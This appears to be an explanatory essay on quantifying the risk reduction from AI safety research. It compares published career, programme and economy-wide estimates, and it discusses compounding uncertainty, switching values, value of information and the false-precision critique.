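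*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging techniques by how much they speed up AI relative to how much they help alignment, instead of sorting them into safe and dangerous. Its author thinks RLHF does badly on this measure because it mostly helps with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell products. The ratio is a useful reminder that one technique can do both, but it isn't enough to choose between two projects. Suppose one project averts 2,000 microdooms and speeds up AI by five weeks, and another averts 50 and speeds it up by less than a day. The second averts more for each week lost, 500 microdooms against 400. But if each lost week adds 190 microdooms, the first project averts a net 1,050 and the second about 30.

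## Published calculations, worked through

Most published calculations estimate the value of the whole field of AI safety, one person's career, or a dollar of funding, and hardly any estimate the value of a single agenda. A career estimate is easier because its author can guess how much the field reduces risk and then work out one person's contribution, without deciding which threat that person's research addresses or whether it will succeed. A funder choosing between two alignment teams has to answer those questions, but she can use career estimates to check her own numbers.

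### The Global Priorities Project's calculator

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project published an online calculator, based on a method of Cotton-Barratt's, for the probability that one person who joins the AI safety community averts an existential catastrophe by doing so. Users enter three numbers:

1. R, the existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do.
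2. N, the size of the safety research community by the time developers build such systems.
3. d, the share of the bad scenarios that doubling this community would avert.

If returns to effort are logarithmic, one more person is worth

R × d × ln((N + 1)/N) / ln 2

With invented inputs of 10% for R, 1,000 for N and 10% for d, this is about 14 microdooms.

The result depends heavily on N, which nobody knows because it depends on when the AI arrives. Suppose the community is equally likely to have 1,000 or 10,000 members by then. One more person reduces risk by 14.4 microdooms in the first case and 1.4 in the second, or 7.9 on average. Entering the average size of 5,500 instead gives only 2.6. Cotton-Barratt concluded from this effect that early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest, because less work will have gone into the problem and each extra unit of work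 achieves more.

One commenter objected that the eventual size of the community might not be the right input, since each person's work is probably worth more now than at the end. Someone replied that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a community that is larger at the end will usually have been larger along the way. Another commenter said the calculator only replaced one confusing question with two others. Someone answered that the new questions were still hard, but much easier to have an intuition about.

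The makers expected their answers to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. They noted that fewer than 10 billion people are alive, who together may have a large influence over the future. If a safety career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, a person can probably find a better use for their share of that influence. The chance in the invented example is more than 100,000 times this threshold, so it would pass even if it were a thousand times too high. But an estimate with errors that large can't help the funder choose between two teams whose values differ by a factor of two.

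Cotton-Barratt also planned a model that would distinguish between kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a $119,670 grant for it. The model was to cover different AI arrival dates and architectures, and to use past predictions to estimate how much worse people are at solving distant problems than near ones. This model is closer to the funder's problem because the brain-inspired agenda depends on which architecture comes first.

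### From a researcher to a dollar

An estimator can get a value per dollar by dividing a researcher's value by their cost. In its 2017 model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Oxford Prioritisation Project estimated this cost at about $1.8 million over a career, with a range of $1 million to $3 million. If a researcher averts 14.4 microdooms, spending $1 million would avert about eight, or between five and 14 across the cost range.

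The cost has to include more than salaries. The institute planned to spend only about half of its 2019 budget on research staff, so counting only their pay would make each dollar look about twice as effective as it was. 80,000 Hours has used about $100,000 per worker per year, while effective altruism organisations surveyed in 2018 valued a senior hire at an average of $3 million over three years. The survey figure is ten times as high per year, but it measures how much an organisation thinks a person is worth, so it shouldn't be used as a cost.

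Any estimate of value per dollar from that time is also out of date. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the field had $3.28 million in 2015 and expected $10.5 million in 2017. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) If returns are logarithmic in annual spending, an extra dollar in 2024 achieved about a thirtieth as much as one in 2015.

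### A career under different opinions

Taylor made his 2022 table to find out how far his opinions would have to change before a career in AI safety stopped looking very valuable. Each column represents a set of views about AI and the long-term future. At the time, he estimated a 10% chance of AGI within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 50.

The structure is easiest to see with one set of numbers. Take his 20% chance of AGI within 20 years, and his 10% chance that the alignment community averts disaster where its work could matter. Suppose that, given AGI, there is a 25% chance of being in such a situation, and that 5,000 people work in the field. One person then averts

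20% × 25% × 10% / 5,000 = 0.0001%

or one microdoom. Taylor multiplied the probability by the number of people whose lives are at stake. With today's eight billion people, one microdoom is worth 8,000 lives. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, it is worth ten billion. The number of future people can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than a million, far more than any plausible change in the other inputs.

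Taylor found that a safety career looks unimportant only to someone who is confident that the field will have plenty of people, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably go extinct soon anyway. It is hard to avoid this result by calling a vast future unlikely, because the probability of such a future has to shrink as fast as its population grows. For the largest futures he considered, the probability would have to be below about 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>.

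A commenter pointed out that Taylor's result depended heavily on the value of the far future, which shouldn't settle the choice between AI alignment and, say, biosecurity or AI policy. Taylor agreed. He had been comparing AI safety with an ordinary academic career, and had no idea whether careers in those other fields were more or less valuable. The value of the far future shouldn't settle the choice between two alignment teams either, because the size of the future multiplies both estimates equally.

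### Three microdoom estimates

The microdoom estimates of 2023 assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%. The main version has three inputs: a current workforce of 350, an "ideal" workforce of 100,000, and a 20-point reduction in risk if the workforce reaches its ideal size. Returns are logarithmic, so a workforce of n people reduces risk by

20% × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

The value of one more career is the difference between this figure for 351 people and for 350:

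20% × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.00496%

The result is 49.6 microdooms, published as 49. It depends mostly on the current workforce and the 20 points. Doubling the current workforce or halving the 20 points cuts the result roughly in half, but raising the ideal workforce from 100,000 to 10 million lowers it only to 35.

The second version assumes that each person reduces risk by the same amount. If going from 350 people to 10,000 lowers risk by ten percentage points, one more career lowers it by 10% / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms.

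The third version allows for large differences in people's impact. It assumes that the 350 people already in the field together reduce risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction.

| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| 20th | 16 |
| 30th | 20 |
| 40th | 24 |
| 50th (median) | 31 |
| 60th | 41 |
| 70th | 61 |
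| 80th | 106 |
| 90th | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is higher than the 90th percentile because a few people at the top contribute so much. An exact Pareto distribution in which a tenth of people have 90% of the impact would have a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of 118, so the published percentiles come from a somewhat more skewed curve.

The 286 is an average, ten points divided by 350 people, while the 49.6 is a marginal value. The logarithmic version implies a similar average, with the first 350 people lowering risk by 10.2 points, or 291 microdooms each. So the skewed version doesn't show that a new career is worth six times what the logarithmic version suggests. If a new person is worth 49.6 microdooms on average and the skew is the same, the median new person is worth only about 5.

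### The same formula with a larger field

The field has grown since 2023. In September 2025, McAleese counted about 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff and 500 others at AI safety organisations. McAleese uses these organisations as a proxy for the field, so the count leaves out people elsewhere who spend part of their time on safety, such as a language-model researcher who also develops alignment methods. One row of the table assumes that the count missed half the field.

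| Workforce | Value of one more career, in microdooms |
|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 estimate) | 49.6 |
| 600 (technical staff, 2025) | 28.9 |
| 1,100 (all staff, 2025) | 15.8 |
| 2,200 (if the count missed half) | 7.9 |

Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate for another year, it had about 1,330 people by September 2026, and one more career was worth 13 microdooms. That figure is lower because the field was larger. By the same formula, growing from 350 people to 1,100 lowered the risk by two percentage points.

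The funder can use the 15.8 figure as a benchmark for an agenda. Invented agenda A was worth 600 microdooms and agenda B 960. Under the logarithmic formula, about 39 extra people spread across the field would avert as much risk as agenda A, and about 62 would avert as much as agenda B. If agenda A needs a hundred people, either it is a poor use of them or the funder has underestimated one of its factors. The comparison is rough, because the 20 points used to calculate the benchmark are also a guess.

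### Discounting and the length of the danger

The 2023 estimates valued a microdoom at $40 million, counting 8,000 present lives at $5,000 each, roughly what GiveWell's top charities need to save one. Their creator concluded that GiveWell would recommend almost nothing but AI safety organisations if it simply wanted to save the most lives.

A commenter replied that estimates built from guesses should be adjusted heavily towards a sceptical starting point, an argument that GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had made in 2011. Even in global health, where analysts can check results, they tend to find unwarranted optimism when they look more closely at a promising estimate. The commenter thought AI safety work was critical, but was more sceptical of very high estimates for it because nobody gets comparable feedback.

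Another commenter multiplied the median of 31 microdooms by a possible future population of 10<sup>36</sup> and found that each second of safety research could be worth about 10<sup>22</sup> lives. This commenter also distrusted the result, because most research has little value, somebody else might have done it later, and its influence usually fades soon after publication. None of the three estimates includes the second of these factors, the counterfactual share.

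The most technical objection was about how long the danger lasts. Suppose some work lowers the risk of extinction this century by 100 microdooms, from 20% to 19.99%. If the danger then ends, the work averts 100 microdooms. If each of the next nine centuries also has a 20% risk, humanity has a 13% chance of surviving all nine, so the work lowers the total risk by 13 microdooms. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists confusing the risk in one period with cumulative risk among the errors that make such work look more valuable than it is. Two funders who agree completely about AI could still differ by a factor of seven on the value of this work if they disagree about later risks, though they would rank two alignment teams the same way.

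### Why two career estimates differ 860-fold

Hazem's 2026 calculator is also about one more career, but its original settings imply only about 0.02 microdooms. The microdoom formula gives 15.8 for the same field of 1,100 people. Three differences explain the gap:

| | Microdoom formula | Hazem's settings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk from doubling the field's effort | 1.2 points | 0.0375 points | 32 |
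| What one person adds | 1 person to 1,100 | 1.7 research-years to 15,000 | 8 |
| Counterfactual share | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |

The first row accounts for most of the difference between the estimates. The 0.0375 points are 5% of Hazem's 0.75% risk of catastrophe, while the 1.2 points follow from assuming that an ideal workforce would remove 20 points of risk.

The second row depends on when AGI arrives. Hazem, then a first-year university student, expected to graduate in 2029 and work for about 3.6 years before AGI. He counted a beginner as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years and 0.7 after that, which gives 1.7 research-years. The microdoom formula adds one average researcher to the workforce and has no term for how long they stay.

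Hazem valued even 0.02 microdooms as the equivalent of $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, because he counted about 90 billion present and future people. He meant this as a lower limit that sceptics could accept. After a forecaster corrected the 0.75%, Hazem wrote that he didn't know where the figure had come from, that he probably hadn't checked it when he used the AI model Claude to find sources, and that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Replacing the 0.75% with the forecasters' published 25% raises the value of the career to about 0.6 microdooms, which is still only a twenty-fifth of 15.8.

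### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains researchers, measures its programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. The number of QARYs is the time a person spends on research, multiplied by three weights:

- Scientist-equivalence compares an hour of this type of researcher's work with an hour of a research scientist's.
- Ability compares the person with a researcher of a standard level.
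- Relevance compares the topic with adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

For example, if a student's time is worth half a scientist's, her ability is standard, and her topic is twice as relevant as adversarial robustness, a year of her research counts as 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 QARY. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

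| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, an AI conference | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| MLSS, for students | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
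| Atlas, for students | 4.7 | 43 | $9 million |
| Imaginary prize for research on power aversion | 9,900 | 490 | $50,000 |

The best real programme looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. It is hard to believe that a $5,200 social event produces 150 years of research nobody would otherwise have done. The center warns against taking the numbers out of context.

The last row matters most to a funder choosing between agendas. The imaginary prize copies the Trojan Detection Challenge, but offers $15,000 less in awards and has a more relevant topic. It produces 19 times as many QARYs, so nearly the whole advantage comes from the relevance weight. This weight is the part of the calculation closest to an agenda's value, and users have to supply it from their own judgement.

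Comparisons between programmes for students and for professionals also depend on how the value of research changes over time. The center values research done next year 20% less than research done today, because a field grows from its early members. It reasons that if interpretability had started a year earlier, the subfield might now have 20% more researchers. At that rate, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks that safety research will become 20% more valuable each year, because it needs more advanced models to study, would trade one research year today for only 0.23 in eight years' time. The value of a student who starts research then differs by a factor of about 26 between the two views.

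The center did not estimate risk reduction because that would have required strong assumptions about how research years turn into better outcomes. It can quickly observe how many researchers a programme reaches and which topics they choose. The drawback is that QARYs don't count work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. Converting QARYs to microdooms at a fixed rate would not change the ranking of the programmes, so it would mainly help to compare them with things other than research.

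### Simulating a project that may backfire

A 2023 model by Rethink Priorities covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity. The software draws 150,000 sets of values and calculates the outcome for each, including whether the project helps, does nothing or causes a catastrophe.

By default, the model gives a small AI misalignment project a 3.6% chance of making any difference, so the project has an effect in only about 5,400 of the 150,000 runs. In most of those, it doesn't change whether people survive. The result depends entirely on the few remaining runs, some of which may contain enormous future populations. If the model allows for a long future, the average therefore switches between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of runs.

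The result depends mostly on the time until extinction and the speed at which people settle other star systems. By default, the model greatly reduces their effect by ignoring everything more than a thousand years away. These two inputs have nothing to do with alignment research and would be the same for any two alignment projects.

Rethink Priorities has a separate module for research, with a chance of finding an improvement and a chance that people adopt it, much like the product formula. But the module covers only research on global health and animal welfare. The existential-risk part treats a project as a direct intervention with some chance of changing the yearly risk, so an interpretability team can't enter its chances of success and adoption separately.

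### Jones's model of the whole economy

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated what share of its income a country should spend on reducing this risk. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

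In his model, the risk that remains after a country has spent the equivalent of g years' GDP is

δ<sub>0</sub> × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)<sup>g</sup>]

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the share of that fraction that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk that materialises after ten years, with φ and ξ both at 50%. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people alive today.

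Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was far above current spending. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 3,000 times what *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives for worldwide AI safety spending in 2024.

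However, the baseline result doesn't seem to follow from its inputs. After allowing for the ten-year wait, Jones values a life at about 120 years of average consumption. Spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, which is worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that risk, a benefit worth 0.3 of a year's GDP. The recommended spending totals 1.58 years' GDP, but the reduction it buys is worth only 0.4 of a year's GDP.

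The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures income in ten-year periods but values a life in single years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times too valuable relative to the cost. With consistent units, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The published 15.8% is the right answer for a risk of 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. Jones's modest allowance for future generations triples the value of survival and would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk. Very large spending can still be justified, but only by assuming a higher risk than Jones's baseline or giving weight to future people.

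In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the surveys behind the risk figure and the assumed effectiveness of spending. He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposed safeguards affect how companies build AI. For comparison, he put US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

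The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the harder problem for research funders. Nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety, so ξ is a guess about the effect of spending thousands of times more than any current budget. It also combines every kind of research and regulation into one number.

### Which factors the calculations include

The table compares these calculations with the factors in the product formula. It omits the Oxford Prioritisation Project's cost per researcher because an estimator can combine that figure with any of the career estimates. None of the calculations estimates p, a and f separately for alignment research, and only the QARY weights distinguish between research topics.

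| Calculation | What it values | Total risk (R) | Removable share (s) | Success, adoption and removal (p, a, f) | Counterfactual share (c) | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project | One more person | Yes, after all safety work | No | Combined in the effect of a doubling | Only through diminishing returns | No |
| Taylor | One career | Yes | No | Combined in the field's chance of averting disaster | Only through a later correction for diminishing returns | No |
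| Microdoom estimates | One career | Assumed to be above 20% | No | Combined in the total reduction | Only through diminishing returns, in one version | No |
| Hazem | One career | Yes | No | Combined in the effect of a doubling | Yes, 30% | No |
| Center for AI Safety | A training programme or event | No | Partly, in the relevance weight | Partly, in the relevance and ability weights | Yes, for the programme | No |
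| Rethink Priorities | A project | Yes | No | Combined in the chance and size of an effect | No separate term | Yes |
| Jones | A country's total spending | Yes | No | Combined in φ and ξ | No | No |

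## How the answer moves when the inputs change

Hazem's calculator and the microdoom formula gave values for one career that differed 860-fold, because they used different inputs. A funder who has multiplied six guesses can work out how far off her own answer might be, and whether an error that large would change her choice between two agendas.

### How errors multiply

Suppose she gives each of the six factors a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom, meaning she is 90% sure that the true value lies within it. A convenient model treats each factor as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be more than double the median as it is to be less than half of it. A factor with a median of 10% has a range from about 3.2% to 32%.

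If the six errors are independent, some push the product up while others push it down, so they partly cancel. Let w<sub>1</sub> be the width of the first range in factors of ten, and so on. The width of the product's range is

w = √(w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² + … + w<sub>6</sub>²)

When six inputs each have a 90% range that spans a factor of ten, the 90% range of their product spans a factor of 10<sup>√6</sup>, or about 280. If the median for agenda A is 600 microdooms, its range runs from about 36 to 10,000.

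If the errors are fully correlated, the widths add up and the range is a million-fold. Errors can be nearly this correlated when one attitude drives every guess. For example, an enthusiast may overrate the agenda's chance of success, its appeal to developers and the share of the threat it would remove.

The lognormal is only an approximation here, because it allows values above 100%, which a probability can't have. Agenda A's removable share is 50%, so a tenfold range around it would run from 16% to 158%. An input that large needs a narrower range or a distribution that stops at 100%.

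### Mean and median

The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median, because being wrong by a factor of three adds more on the high side than it takes away on the low side. The ratio between them is

mean / median = e<sup>σ²/2</sup>

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. For one factor with a tenfold range, σ is 0.70 and the mean is 1.28 times the median. For the product of six independent factors, it is about 4.3 times the median. (For six fully correlated factors, the formula makes it nearly 7,000 times the median, which would put agenda A's mean above 400%. The approximation has clearly failed by then.)

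Ranking agendas by median can give a different order from ranking them by mean. Suppose agenda A has a median of 600 microdooms and a mean of 2,600, and the funder knows that agenda B's value is exactly 960. B ranks higher by median, but A ranks higher by mean. An expected-value calculation needs the mean, because expected risk reduction is an average over the ways the work might turn out. A funder who backed a hundred independent agendas like A would reduce risk by roughly a hundred times the mean, and most of that reduction would come from a few of them.

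She should multiply her original estimate by 4.3 if she wrote down the middle of each range. If she instead wrote down 10% for A's success because she would bet at those odds, the 10% already averages over everything she is unsure about. The same goes for her other factors, so 600 is already the mean and needs no correction, and the median is only about 140.

### An attempt to dissolve AI risk

The choice of average was central to a 2022 dispute. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, posted online under the name Froolow, the health economist Alex Bates argued that researchers had overestimated the risk because they ignored the uncertainty in their inputs. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if AGI were built.

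Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to the Future Fund's question and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for a probability at each of six steps. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation with 5,000 rounds, each of which picked one person's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the six. About half the results were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The headline figure, an average of all 5,000 results, was 1.6%.

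The simulation produces many low results because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% keeps the product at 1.3%.

The method came from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which asked why people see no aliens when multiplying reasonable guesses for each factor suggests there should be plenty. The paper pointed out that using a single number for a factor amounts to claiming complete certainty about it. Bates borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but an empty sky is unsurprising because it has a 50% chance of happening.

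The question of how many aliens exist is a poor guide to AI risk, though, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, pointed out that if a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. The commenter also noticed that the 1.6% contradicts Bates's own simulation, because if 7.6% of possible worlds have a risk above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall risk.

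The 1.6% is so low because it is a geometric mean of odds. You calculate this by turning each of the n probabilities into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and turning the result back into a probability. For 1% and 49%, this gives about 9%, while the arithmetic mean is 25%. Suppose somebody offers a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, and you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking, but using 9% would lead you to turn it down. This example came from a commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation but was not speaking for it.

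The comment thread contains enough figures to separate the effect of the averages from the effect of the uncertainty:

| Calculation from the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Simulate, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Simulate, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
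| The same, without the most extreme tenth of answers to each step | about 7% |

When Bates used arithmetic means, replacing single numbers with distributions made almost no difference, and Bates attributed the small gap to missing answers. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from changing the kind of average and the stage at which Bates took it.

Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and thought that no single average was a good substitute for the whole distribution. Several commenters agreed that the geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool the opinions of equally well-informed forecasters. But Bates's 5,000 results were meant to represent worlds we might live in, and the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the chances in each world.

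Even 9.7% may understate what the 42 people believed. Somebody who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned AI would be hard to contain, and mixing one person's answers with another's loses that connection. Bates admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave an average answer of 23%. The answers are also four years old, so the funder shouldn't use any of these figures for R today.

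### Finding where the ranking changes

Agendas A and B share R, so an error in R doesn't affect which one ranks higher. Errors in the other factors can, and the funder can find the value of each factor at which the ranking changes.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, defines a switching value as the value a variable would have to reach for an option to stop being worth the money or become less attractive than another option. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives an example for an imaginary project with benefits of £3,540,000, an initial investment of £2,000,000 and other costs of £958,000. The investment could rise to £2,582,000 before the project stopped being worthwhile. An analyst can find that figure with algebra or by trying numbers in a spreadsheet.

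B's value is proportional to each of its factors, so B loses its lead over A if any one of them falls below 600/960, or 62.5%, of its current value. For example, B's share of the risk is 10%, so its switching value is 6.25%. A also overtakes B if any one of A's factors rises by more than 60%.

| Factor | B now | B loses its lead below | A now | A takes the lead above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable share (s) | 10% | 6.25% | 50% | 80% |
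| Success probability (p) | 50% | 31.25% | 10% | 16% |
| Adoption probability (a) | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Removal fraction (f) | 60% | 37.5% | 60% | 96% |
| Counterfactual share (c) | 20% | 12.5% | 20% | 32% |

A is unlikely to take the lead by removing 96% of its threat, because hardly any method removes that much. But few people could say with confidence that A's chance of success is 10% and not 16%. The cautious estimator split B's success into three stages and got 27%. B lost its lead because that is below 31.25%.

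Cost also has a switching value, since agenda B averts more risk per dollar than agenda A only if it costs less than 1.6 times as much.

### Changing several inputs at once

The table changes one input at a time. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains that this is appealing because you know which input moved the result. But changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. If B's share of the risk is 7.5% and its chance of success is 40%, both inputs are above their switching values, but B is worth 576 microdooms, less than A. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed highly cited papers from many fields and found that 34% of the analyses changed one input at a time, a method it considers deficient, while 41% explored the inputs together.

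The usual way to do that is Monte Carlo simulation, which Bates and Rethink Priorities both used. To compare two agendas, the funder calculates results for both in every round. She should draw R once per round and use it for both agendas, because separate draws would add differences between them that don't exist.

If each agenda's other five factors have independent tenfold ranges, B comes out ahead in about 58% of rounds, rising to about 76% if the ranges are only twofold. B is the better choice either way because its mean is higher. However, the estimate for the top-ranked agenda in a list tends to be too high and needs correcting downwards.

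Simulation can also show which inputs cause most of the spread, though often no single input does. In their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found that fixing any one of four risk factors left much of the uncertainty about total harm, and that all four contributed about equally. The product formula behaves the same way when its factors are equally uncertain. Learning one of the six exactly would narrow the 280-fold range only to about 170-fold. But if one factor had a hundredfold range and the other five had tenfold ranges, the product would have a 1,000-fold range, and learning the hundredfold factor exactly would narrow it to about 170-fold.

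A simulation tests the inputs but not the formula, however many rounds the funder runs. Earlier, adding a second route to impact put agenda A ahead of B, with all the original factors unchanged. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the relationships between layers of protection matter too. In the model he examines, someone with no idea how likely each layer is to hold should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears. So the funder should also compare results from the formula with and without the routes she is unsure about.

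### What it is worth to learn an input

In the discussion of the 1.6%, Bates defended the use of distributions with an example. Suppose your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and a builder tells you that the risk is 50% if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The average risk may still be 10%, but you now have reason to find out who did the wiring, because you would sell or rewire the house if it was Smith and do very little if it wasn't.

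The value of information is the expected result if you could learn something before choosing, minus the expected result of the best choice you could make now. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program*, a study of patients with head and neck cancer, describes the value of perfect information as the most a decision maker would pay for it.

Suppose the funder thinks B's share of the risk is equally likely to be 4% or 16%. The average is still 10%. Each percentage point of share is worth 96 microdooms, so B is worth either 384 or 1,536, and A is worth 600 either way. (In reality, A's share might change as well if B's threat turned out to be smaller.)

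| B's share of the risk | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 384 | A |
| 16% | 600 | 1,536 | B |
| Average, choosing now | 600 | 960 | B |

If she has to choose now, she funds B and expects to avert 960 microdooms. If she could learn the share first, she would fund A half the time and B half the time, for an average of (600 + 1,536) / 2 = 1,068. Learning the share would therefore avert 108 more microdooms on average. If the research's effect is proportional to its funding, she could spend about a tenth of her budget on finding out and still do as well as funding B now.

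Now suppose the share is equally likely to be 8% or 12%. B is then worth 768 or 1,152, more than A in either case. She is still uncertain about the share, but the information is worth nothing to her because she would fund B whatever she learned.

Real studies are also imperfect. If the two possibilities are again 4% and 16%, and a study that reports "low" or "high" is right 80% of the time, then after a report of "low", B is worth 80% × 384 + 20% × 1,536, or 614 microdooms. That is still more than A, so she would still choose B, and the study is worthless for this decision. If the study is right 90% of the time, a report of "low" would reduce B to 499. She would then switch to A, and the study is worth about 50 microdooms. The study is worth something only if its accuracy is above 81%.

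Health economists often combine these methods. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support*, a study of devices that keep patients alive when their hearts fail after a heart attack, changed key inputs one at a time, ran 10,000 simulations, and calculated the value of learning all the inputs and of learning particular groups of them. If we use the tenfold ranges from the simulation above and treat 600 and 960 as means, learning any one of the ten factors the agendas don't share is worth roughly 80 microdooms, and learning all ten is worth roughly 400. Murray and colleagues recommend using the value of information to decide which experiments on AI risk to run first.

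Which facts are worth learning depends on the decision. Bates thought that finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions, and that the most useful question to investigate was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. That may be right for a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety. But even a perfect measurement of R would not help the funder choose between A and B unless she also learned something from it about the factors that differ between them.

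## Whether the numbers give false precision

On the invented figures, agenda B averts 960 microdooms and agenda A averts 600. Nobody could know either value that exactly. Critics call this false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. Rounding 960 to "about a thousand" would not satisfy them, because their argument is about the choice as well as the digits:

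1. The inputs are guesses by people with no record of accuracy on such questions.
2. The product carries all the errors in the inputs.
3. Someone who picks the highest of many noisy estimates picks partly for error.
4. So the numbers should not decide the choice.

Everyone agrees that errors compound when estimates are multiplied. In the earlier calculation, six independent factors, each with a tenfold range, gave a product with a 280-fold range. The funder can still choose the agenda with the higher mean if she has calculated the means properly, but people disagree about whether she can do that.

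### Guesses without a track record

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can use physics to estimate how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In the tournament where the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 3%, a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

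A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing a difference between the two forecasters' scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

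They object only to using these numbers in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which would include the funder.

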